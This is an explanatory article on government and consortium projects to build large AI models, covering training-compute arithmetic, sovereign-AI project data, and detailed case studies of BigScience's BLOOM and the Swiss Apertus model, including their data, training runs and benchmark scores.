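# Public and consortium projects to build large AI models

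## What a large AI model costs and how governments take part

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of text, and can therefore write, answer questions and translate. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Governments, universities and groups of countries have tried to build their own large models. Some lend researchers time on supercomputers. Others have formed consortia, paid companies to produce a national model, or planned shared laboratories like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. How far these efforts can go depends heavily on the cost of building and running a large model.

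### What goes into a model

Building a model takes data, compute and a skilled team, and keeping it running also takes money. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single additions or multiplications) or GPU-hours (one AI processor working for one hour).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software feeds trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts the parameters, the internal numbers that determine the model's output. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller, selected datasets, such as example answers, people's ratings of its replies, or documents in one language or profession. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training".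 Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

Each stage favours large companies for a different reason, according to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for public funding of open AI. Pretraining occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months and needs engineers who can keep them running. Post-training depends on user feedback, which companies with popular products collect and rarely share.

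That second advantage has grown. Until about 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates what AI developers build and spend, gives a rough example of what changed. A developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, using new methods for training models to reason. A public project can use those methods too, though Epoch adds that they require a lot of experimentation and high-quality training material that takes time to collect.

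Unlike a software library, which costs almost nothing to host, a large model needs GPUs for every answer, so the cost of running it, called inference, continues for as long as people use it. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a public project releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and then stops, whoever wants to use the model must pay for inference.

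### Counting the compute

Two numbers give a good estimate of the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice that, four operations, which makes six. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

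6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations

Converting operations into GPU-hours requires knowing how many operations a GPU performs each second. Nvidia's H800, a common AI chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that most training uses. No chip sustains its peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The share of the peak that it achieves is called its utilisation. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak, the invented model needs 1.5 × 10^10 seconds of GPU time, or roughly 4 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 4,000 GPUs would finish in a little over six weeks.

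Forty per cent utilisation is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. At those rates, the invented model would take 5 to 11 million GPU-hours. They also assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the run would cost $6 million to $13 million at 40% utilisation, and about $34 million at 15% utilisation and $3.00 per GPU-hour.

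These sums cover only the run that produces the released model. Developers also spend money beforehand on trial runs, failed jobs and models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. At those ratios, a project with a $10 million final run would spend about $45 million to $100 million on compute, before salaries and data. A project that copies proven methods should need fewer experiments, so its final run should take a larger share of the spending. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

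Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. A.X K1, from a South Korean group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, records that pretraining took about 73 days on a cluster that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs. That comes to between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours, so the chips ran at half to three quarters of the assumed speed. Using all 519 billion parameters would have predicted more than 21 million GPU-hours, many times what the cluster could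 deliver in that time.

### The private frontier

The invented model is small by the standards of the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (edition of 5 November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than eighty times as many as the invented model, and Epoch AI estimated its cost at around $500 million. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, which is at least 86 million GPU-hours.

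No good public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, so outsiders lack both inputs to the formula. Analysts can sometimes work backwards from chips and electricity, as Epoch did for GPT-4.5, but that method gives wide ranges. Newer models may well have passed Grok 4, but outsiders cannot say by how much with any confidence.

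Spending on buildings and chips is easier to follow, because listed companies report it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the 2026 plans of five companies after their third-quarter results and reached as much as $828 billion:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
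| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | up to $88 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) leaves out SpaceX and puts spending by the other four at $720–740 billion, with more than $210 billion spent in the third quarter. Much of this equipment serves cloud customers and everyday users, so the totals don't measure the cost of training. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, which is a closer guide to one developer's needs. The largest data centre that Epoch knows of, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If its owner could devote all of it to the invented model at 40% utilisation, the training run would take under three hours.

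### Four forms of public involvement

No public project has money on this scale, and governments have taken part in four main ways.

The lightest way for a government to take part is to grant computing time. It buys or rents a supercomputer and allots hours on it to researchers, who choose their own projects and stay with their employers. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States works this way, as do many national computing centres in Europe. These grants suit a university that wants to study or adapt a model, but they divide the computing time among many projects. Tan and colleagues describe a series of European teams that each trained a model for its own language on public grants, but none had enough compute for a frontier model.

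A consortium concentrates GPU-hours on one model. Independent institutions share the work under an agreement, keep their own staff and budgets, and train on public machines. Volunteers in the BigScience initiative built BLOOM this way on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million GPU-hours on European public machines, enough to train the hypothetical model about twice.

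Governments can also pay companies to build a national model, usually with conditions on who may use the result. For A.X K1, South Korea's science ministry provided grants, SK Telecom supplied the GPUs itself, and anyone may download the weights and use them commercially. With this approach, the engineers already work together under one management and the company has its own reasons to turn the model into a product, but the state depends on a firm whose interests may change.

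The most ambitious form is a joint laboratory, funded by several countries, that employs its own researchers and runs its own computers. Proposals have names such as "CERN for AI", a loose label for pooling countries' money, computers and researchers in one institution, or "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker. Such a laboratory could in principle keep a team together for many years, which neither a computing grant nor a fixed-term consortium guarantees. But it needs a treaty or company charter, a site and a long-term budget before it can train a model, and joint AI laboratories are still mostly at the planning stage.

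### What governments have started, and why

CNAS's database of government AI projects outside the United States and China lists 185 projects, with data to June 2026. Infrastructure, such as data centres, supercomputers and schemes that grant computing time, accounts for 59% of them, models for 32% and data for 9%. CNAS says it counts a project of mixed type under each heading, but the shares add up to exactly 100%, so they are best treated as approximate. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary of 20 August on the same data, gives 184 projects in 67 countries. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the database's first edition, in April, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions.

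These totals depend a good deal on the rules for inclusion. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires a documented government instrument, such as a law or a contract, and a real contribution in money or in kind. The project must also treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes verbal endorsements, most research grants and purchases of off-the-shelf AI services. It also excludes projects that predate December 2022 unless they have received new AI investment since, and therefore leaves out BLOOM, which was released earlier that year. It does count projects that a government has formally announced but not yet started.

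Government investment is far more concentrated than one would expect from the number of projects. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of disclosed government investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. These figures include both announced plans and money already spent.

CNAS groups the reasons governments give under four headings. Security covers protecting sensitive data and having access to advanced systems for defence and intelligence. The economic reasons are investment, jobs and productivity at home. Governments also want systems that reflect local languages and norms, and some fear dependence on the United States or China in itself. "Sovereign AI" is the usual slogan for all four, but it implies more than most people who use it intend. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making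 independent decisions about AI and does not equate it with self-sufficiency.

An obvious objection to a government training its own model is that it could buy access to an existing one, or adapt one, for far less. Most governments with model projects do adapt one, by fine-tuning an open-weight model on local data. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS database that name their starting point, 14 used Meta's Llama. CNAS counted 21 projects that trained models from scratch, and it judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

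Tan and colleagues reply that a company can withdraw what it now offers cheaply. Alibaba ended the free version of its Qwen Code service in April 2026, and press reports suggested that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's open family. The argument is strong against buying access but weaker against adapting an existing model, since weights that a government has already downloaded keep working. The government could still lose access to the next version and, if the licence lets the owner revoke it, the legal right to use the current one.

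CNAS gives a practical example in favor of training a model from scratch. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained itself, and the result translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. CNAS does not say whether Llama Scout was fine-tuned in the same way, so the advantage may come from the fine-tuning rather than from Apertus itself. The canton could also have kept its documents private with Llama Scout, which is an open-weight model. Training its own model gives a country control over the training text and the timing of new versions. It does not remove dependence on foreign hardware suppliers, because Nvidia alone provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

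## BLOOM and the BigScience volunteers

The BigScience workshop ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a supercomputer that the French government funds. BigScience itself paid nobody, and most of its members took part as volunteers. They published their plans, data choices and training problems along with the model, so BLOOM is a well-documented example of a consortium project that used public compute.

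### The computing grant

In late 2020, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, began talking to two French public bodies. GENCI buys national supercomputers, and IDRIS runs one of them, Jean Zay, for the national research agency CNRS. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a study of the collaboration by several of its organisers, the talks soon settled on a model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies trained nearly all models of that size in private, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm. The eventual target was a model about as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, but with more languages and better-documented training text.

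BigScience grew around an application for computing time. GENCI reserved 52 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for 18 weeks. BigScience kept four machines as spares, which left 384 GPUs, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours over the 18 weeks. The grant was for hours of computing, so any dollar value is an estimate. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range that Denain and Wu assumed for a newer Nvidia chip, renting those hours would cost $1.7 million to $3.5 million.

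BigScience also used Jean Zay for trial runs and evaluations. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, estimates that the final run caused 37% of the carbon emissions from all this computing. Emissions are a rough guide to computing time, but the final run's share is well above that at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, as one would expect of a project that copied a known design.

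### Languages and training text

BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to join the project. On the advice of language communities, it then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages of Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the text was processed. The organisers wanted speakers involved because software that sorts web pages by language makes mistakes that only a speaker would notice. The final list had 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

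This rule favoured the languages of people who turned up. The list includes Basque and Wolof but not German, Russian or Japanese.

The training text, called ROOTS, came to 1.6 terabytes in 498 datasets. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes how volunteers assembled 62% of it. At a series of hackathons, some organised with Masakhane, a network for African-language technology, participants listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Others proposed local websites, and the team pulled those pages from the archives of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. BigScience added OSCAR partly to reach the volume of text that its computing budget called for, and partly to allow a fair comparison with earlier models, which had relied on similar web text.

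Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, which were meant to keep text "written by humans for humans" whatever its content or grammar. A bug restricted the source code from GitHub to files under the GPL, a family of open-source licences.

The volunteers had much less influence over the amount of text in each language. English makes up about 30% of ROOTS, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. The 21 Niger-Congo languages, nearly half of the natural languages on the list, together make up less than 0.03%.

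BigScience asked some text owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. When BLOOM was released, BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the 498 training datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners.

### Sizing and training the model

The group that chose BLOOM's design first tested options on models of 1.3 billion parameters, as Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, explain. They then used scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how performance improves with model size and training text. The laws of the time suggested that the best use of the grant was a model of 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens. The group chose at least 300 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would get enough text. With compute fixed, that meant a smaller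 model, and they settled on 176 billion parameters. BLOOM eventually trained on 366 billion tokens, so the compute formula gives:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations

BLOOM used about a fifteenth of the compute of the hypothetical model in the previous section. Grok 4 used roughly 1,300 times as much as BLOOM.

Training took about three and a half months in 2022 and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Dividing the formula's operation count by the GPU-hours gives about 10^14 operations a second for each GPU, or 32% of the A100's peak. The BLOOM paper reports half of the peak. Most of the gap arises because the training software also counts calculations that it repeats to save memory, which the formula leaves out.

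The worst problems came before the main run. Test models of 104 billion parameters, trained on an older type of GPU, became numerically unstable and never recovered. The team suspected that the cause was a number format that could not represent very large values. The newer A100 GPU supports a format with a wider range, and switching to it solved the problem. BLOOM also kept an extra stabilising step that had improved the test models, although it lowered scores from 43.5% to 42.2% in small trials.

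The main training run went fairly smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically and the software saved the model's state every three hours. A bug in the data-loading code and a shortage of disk space stopped training for five to ten hours at a time. The model's prediction error jumped once and quickly came down.

While BLOOM was training, researchers at DeepMind published new scaling laws, which implied that most large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Under these laws, the best use of BigScience's budget was a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience could hardly have trained such a model even if the laws had been published earlier, because ROOTS contained only about 341 billion tokens and good multilingual text was scarce. The team responded by training BLOOM on another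 25 billion tokens of text it had already seen.

### How the volunteers made decisions

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher count of 66 countries, along with 250 organisations, but may include everyone who signed up.

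The project started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, covering subjects from engineering and data to law and ethics. Volunteer chairs ran the groups and held a joint call every two weeks. Decisions were made by consensus, which meant answering the concerns of everyone who was affected or knew the subject before moving on. Most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could join, though live meetings worked better for difficult points.

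Reaching consensus was slow, and the computing grant set a fixed date for the start of training. Tasks that should have been done in sequence, such as agreeing on rules for data and then collecting it, had to be done in parallel. Akiki and colleagues report that when a deadline approached, Hugging Face often used its own resources to solve problems, and they doubt that the project would have succeeded without this help. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme.

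BigScience never became a legal entity, mainly because setting one up would have taken too long. Its informal status let company researchers join without formal approval from their managers, but it discouraged firms with cautious legal departments. It also prevented the project from hiring staff, paying contributors or buying licences for text.

The evidence on how members felt is limited. Only 24 people answered the closing survey, probably the more committed ones, and the people who reported the results had helped run the project. Respondents rated communication within groups highly and communication between groups much lower. They wanted more steering and funding. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project.

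The authorship lists give firmer evidence about who did the technical work. The BLOOM paper credits 28 people with engineering, including staff of GENCI and IDRIS. It also names 35 major contributors, people who were indispensable to the project or gave it more than a fifth of their time. The design study and the ROOTS paper each have five joint lead authors, four of whom worked at Hugging Face. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model on existing web text. The wider membership mattered most for the choice of languages and sources, and for the legal and ethical work.

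### The charter and the licence

The ethical charter was a moral commitment, rather than a contract, to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Drafting it was difficult because arguments over values became emotional and few people engaged until a first draft existed. Members adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached those too busy to debate but left less room for nuance. The working groups used the charter to guide their choice of data, and researchers had to commit to it before getting access to the public part of ROOTS.

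BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model free of charge, including commercially, but sets 13 restrictions on harmful uses. The restrictions also cover models made by fine-tuning BLOOM or by training on its outputs. The source code has a separate, ordinary open-source licence. Open-source licences do not normally limit what people may use software for, so BLOOM is an open-weight model but not open source in the strict sense. Enforcement is a weak point because BigScience was not a legal entity and could not itself take anyone to court.

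### How BLOOM scored

The scores below come from the BLOOM paper and compare models from 2022 or earlier. The HumanEval score is the share of a set of programming problems that a model solved on its first attempt. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. M2M is a much smaller model built only for translation.

| Test | BLOOM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
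| HumanEval | 15.5% | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters): 15.4%; Codex (12 billion): 28.8% |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | M2M: 25.5 |
| English to French | 45.0 | M2M: 42.0 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | M2M: 26.9 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | M2M: 2.2 |

BLOOM translated well between languages with plenty of training text, and very poorly into Yoruba, which made up only 90 megabytes of ROOTS. On programming problems it did no better than an open model with about a ninth of its parameters. On HELM, a broad set of English tests from Stanford, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than newer models, including Meta's OPT, a mostly English model of about the same size.

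One explanation is the number of languages. In the design study, Le Scao and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same amount of web text, one in English only and one in 13 languages. On English tasks, the English model scored 41.7% and the multilingual one 38.6%. Guessing would score 33.3%, so the multilingual model's gain over chance was more than a third smaller. This penalty may shrink as models grow, because the study also found that larger models coped better with many languages. Le Scao and colleagues report in the BLOOM paper that BLOOM matched or beat OPT on a smaller set of English tasks when each prompt included one worked example, and they take this as a sign that its many languages did not hold it back.

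Another possible explanation is that BLOOM had too many parameters for its 366 billion training tokens, according to the new scaling laws. But nobody trained a smaller model on a trillion tokens of similar text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The third explanation is that BLOOM was only pretrained. BigScience later fine-tuned it on many tasks written as instructions. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, did much better on multilingual reasoning tasks where BLOOM had scored close to chance. But BLOOMZ solved only 12.1% of the programming problems, fewer than BLOOM, probably because its fine-tuning data contained little code to complete. The lack of instruction tuning also cannot explain the gap with OPT, which was not instruction-tuned either.

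### After the release

BigScience released BLOOM and five smaller versions in July 2022, the smallest with about 560 million parameters. Anyone could download the full model, but few could run it. The team's own trial service used a cloud machine with 16 GPUs. At the rental prices above, that machine would cost roughly $210,000 to $420,000 a year.

Most of the documented reuse came from BigScience's own members, who built BLOOMZ and tools for searching text in several languages. Tan and colleagues credit BigScience and two similar groups with prompting a wave of open projects, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is evidence of BigScience's influence on open AI research more than of BLOOM's use. Linåker and colleagues summarise earlier research that suggests why interest in a model like BLOOM would fade quickly. About 1% of models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads,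 and users tend to move on when a newer model appears.

Some BigScience groups carried on after the closing workshop in May 2022. The project led to at least 16 papers, a speech-and-text consortium with European Commission funding, and two follow-up projects. BigCode worked on programming code, and BigLAM worked on material from libraries, archives and museums. None of these efforts trained another general model of BLOOM's size with a thousand volunteers.

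There is no detailed account of why BigScience did not train a successor to BLOOM, but the way it worked suggests several reasons. Its grant paid for one training run, and because it was not a legal entity, it had no staff or budget to carry over to a second. Volunteers had to fit the work around their jobs. Meanwhile, companies began releasing strong open-weight models such as Llama, which groups could adapt cheaply to their own languages. European researchers turned to single-language models and later to consortia such as OpenEuroLLM, whose member institutions have their own staff. Open development continued in newer projects such as Marin, which publishes its whole research process from the first day.

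## Apertus, the Swiss public model

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, on 2 September 2025, three years after BLOOM. Their own researchers built it through a joint programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, whereas BLOOM relied on volunteers. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially, and the team also published its training code and the scripts that rebuild its training text.

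### One team and one machine

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists 102 people: a core team of 17, 70 contributors, 12 advisers and three leaders. Everyone on the core team worked at ETH or EPFL. The leaders were Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH. Thirteen contributors came from CSCS. Two advisers from the law firm Vischer wrote an assessment of the use of training data under Swiss law. The list doesn't show how much time each person gave, and the full-time team was probably much smaller.

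CSCS runs Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips that was among the ten most powerful in the world when Apertus came out. It gave the project computing time on a separate section of about 1,500 machines with four chips each, more than half of Alps. CSCS could update the sections other researchers used and leave this one unchanged until the training run ended. The Apertus engineers could also change the software on their machines without waiting for the centre's system staff.

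As with BLOOM, any dollar value for the grant is an estimate. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, restarts and slow early weeks. The team thinks a repeat with ordinary delays would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At the same rental prices as before, that would cost $13 million to $27 million. Salaries, trial runs and the smaller model would add to the total.

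This arrangement gave the Apertus team more room to change its plans than BigScience had with its fixed 18 weeks. The team planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended this to 15 trillion during the run. It could do so because its training method did not need a fixed end point and the machines were still available.

The drawback was that fewer people had a say in Apertus than in BLOOM. Fluent speakers chose many of BLOOM's sources, whereas the Apertus team took most of its multilingual text from FineWeb-2, an existing web collection. Linåker and colleagues found that most open models likewise involve little outside collaboration before release.

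The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the principles. Among those with an opinion, on average 97% agreed with each one. This is weak evidence of a shared Swiss outlook, because few people would oppose principles such as preventing harm or giving clear answers. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers to controversial questions against the charter, and then trained Apertus towards the higher-scoring answers.

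### The training run

| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus 70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Natural languages | 46 | 1,811 |
| GPUs | 384 | 2,048, later 4,096 |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million | about 6 million |
| Operations | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^24 |

Apertus used about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM and slightly more than the hypothetical model in the first section. The simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the team's more detailed count.

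About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. The text covers 1,811 languages, but the 40 most common account for nearly 98% of the documents in FineWeb-2. The other 1,770 or so probably supplied about 1% of the training text. The team collected Swiss court decisions and parliamentary records but left them out of pretraining to keep the model neutral.

Before the run, the team tested changes to the standard design on small models. Together, the changes let a 3-billion-parameter model reach the same prediction error with 30–40% fewer tokens.

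Most of the early problems came from the supercomputer. Slow storage made training speed swing widely until CSCS moved the data to flash drives. A bug in Nvidia's driver flooded some processor cores with interrupts, so the engineers switched off the feature that caused it. A fault in the Linux kernel crashed whole machines until they patched it. Because the GH200 chip joins its CPU and GPU memory, the operating system sometimes took GPU memory that the training software expected to have to itself. The engineers added a check that at least 90% of a machine's GPU memory was free before it could join a job.

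Once these problems were fixed, the run was much steadier than the team expected. Something still failed every few hours, so the software saved the model every 250 steps. The 70-billion-parameter model produced an invalid number once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to an earlier save. The team had one other setback, when it tried a less precise number format on the smaller model. The format raised speed by 26%, but the prediction error jumped after about 300 billion tokens and the team abandoned the experiment.

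In the last tenth of training, developers usually shrink the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, and scores then tend to rise. The 8-billion-parameter model improved as expected, but the 70-billion-parameter model barely improved. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate had been too low from the start, but a tight schedule left no time to test other values at full scale.

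### Respecting opt-outs and limiting memorised text

Many websites publish a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may copy. Developers who follow these files usually check them when they crawl a page, so a site that blocks AI crawlers in 2025 stays in collections made in 2018. The Apertus team applied the blocks backwards in time:

1. It ranked websites by the amount of text they supplied and took the top million English and the top million non-English sites.
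2. It fetched the robots.txt file of every site it could still reach, as it stood in January 2025.
3. If a site blocked any one of a list of AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl, it deleted that site's text from every crawl from 2013 to 2024.

Excluding sites that block crawlers in robots.txt removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The multilingual collection still held 45 trillion tokens, far more than the training run needed. The effect on quality is harder to judge, since publishers that block crawlers may also have better-edited text than the average site. The method also has gaps, because the team kept text from sites without a robots.txt file, and a newspaper's block doesn't cover copies of its articles on other sites.

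To filter personal data, the team used software that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It would miss names, home addresses and medical details. The team did not apply it to code or mathematics, where it produced too many false alarms. A separate filter removed the 5% of documents that looked most toxic in each of nine languages. The other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity filter.

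The team also changed the training itself to make the model less likely to recite its sources. Ordinary training scores the model on every token. Apertus used a variant of the Goldfish loss, a method from earlier research, which leaves out about 2% of tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is a token, P is the probability that the model gave it, Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether the software skips it. Identical copies of a passage therefore have the same tokens skipped, so the model never learns those tokens through repetition. In a 500-token passage, about ten tokens would be skipped, and a model reciting the passage would have to guess each of them.

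To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training text, repeating some up to 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how much of the true continuation it reproduced in order. The overlap was about 18%, roughly the same as for passages it had never seen.

The method failed on some famous texts. Excluding tables and other repetitive material, the model closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, which move the gaps, so the model can learn words from one copy that are hidden in another. It could well reproduce popular copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, for the same reason.

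The Goldfish loss seems to have done little harm to performance. In trials on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, scores with and without it were close, and the 8-billion model did slightly better with it on nearly every test. But these models were trained on only 83 billion tokens, and they scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether the Goldfish loss reduces knowledge in a fully trained model.

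The team designed Apertus to meet the data rules of the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, described it as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the Act's requirements. By November, the new home page, *Apertus*, had "Responsible at Scale" in the same place, with no mention of the Act there and no reason given for the change.

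The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, scores the summary for the model's second version. The summary received 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness overall, but its section on general information received only 48 for clarity. The lab reviewed the summary and did not test the filters.

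### Scores against similar models

The scores below come from the technical report and are for versions tuned to follow instructions. Global-MMLU is the multilingual version of MMLU, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and SwitzerlandQA is the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. Apertus, OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and EuroLLM are fully open, while the developers of Llama and Qwen publish only the weights.

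| Model | MMLU | Global-MMLU | GSM8K | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 70B** | 69.6 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 61.3 | 88.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 77.8 | 94.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 70.0 |
| **Apertus 8B** | 60.9 | 55.7 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 58.4 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 57.1 | 84.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.1 | 64.0 | 89.5 | 60.7 |

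The Apertus team calls its model the leading fully open model. This is fair for multilingual tests, though on Global-MMLU Apertus leads OLMo 2 only slightly, and OLMo 2 has less than half as many parameters. OLMo 2 is clearly ahead on English knowledge and mathematics. It also averaged 58.3, against 51.4 for Apertus, on tests that the Apertus team held out during development.

Against the open-weight models, the smaller Apertus did relatively better than the larger one. It beat Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on Swiss knowledge, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored below both models it was compared with on all four tests. The performance gap between the two Apertus models is smaller than in most model families, which fits the suspicion about the larger one's learning rate. Part of the deficit in mathematics and code comes from post-training, since most competitors had been trained with reinforcement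 learning on problems with checkable answers and Apertus had not.

Apertus has a clearer advantage in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language. When translating from standard written Romansh into German, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 44.7 for overlap with a human translation, against 35.6 for Llama 3.3. Both models still translated poorly into Romansh.

Apertus 70B complied with about 32% of the requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests that includes attempts to trick the model, compared with 8% for the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 39% for Llama 3.3. The team did not try to make Apertus resist such tricks, because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The team leaves that protection to whoever runs the model.

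There is less independent evidence on quality. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that within weeks of the release some users called Apertus "unusable" and said it couldn't answer basic questions. Artificialy, a Ticino AI company that sells services based on Apertus, told Swissinfo that it often prefers the model for translation between the national languages and for sensitive documents, based on its own unpublished tests. The comparison from the canton of Ticino that CNAS cites also concerns translation.

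### Apertus in 2026

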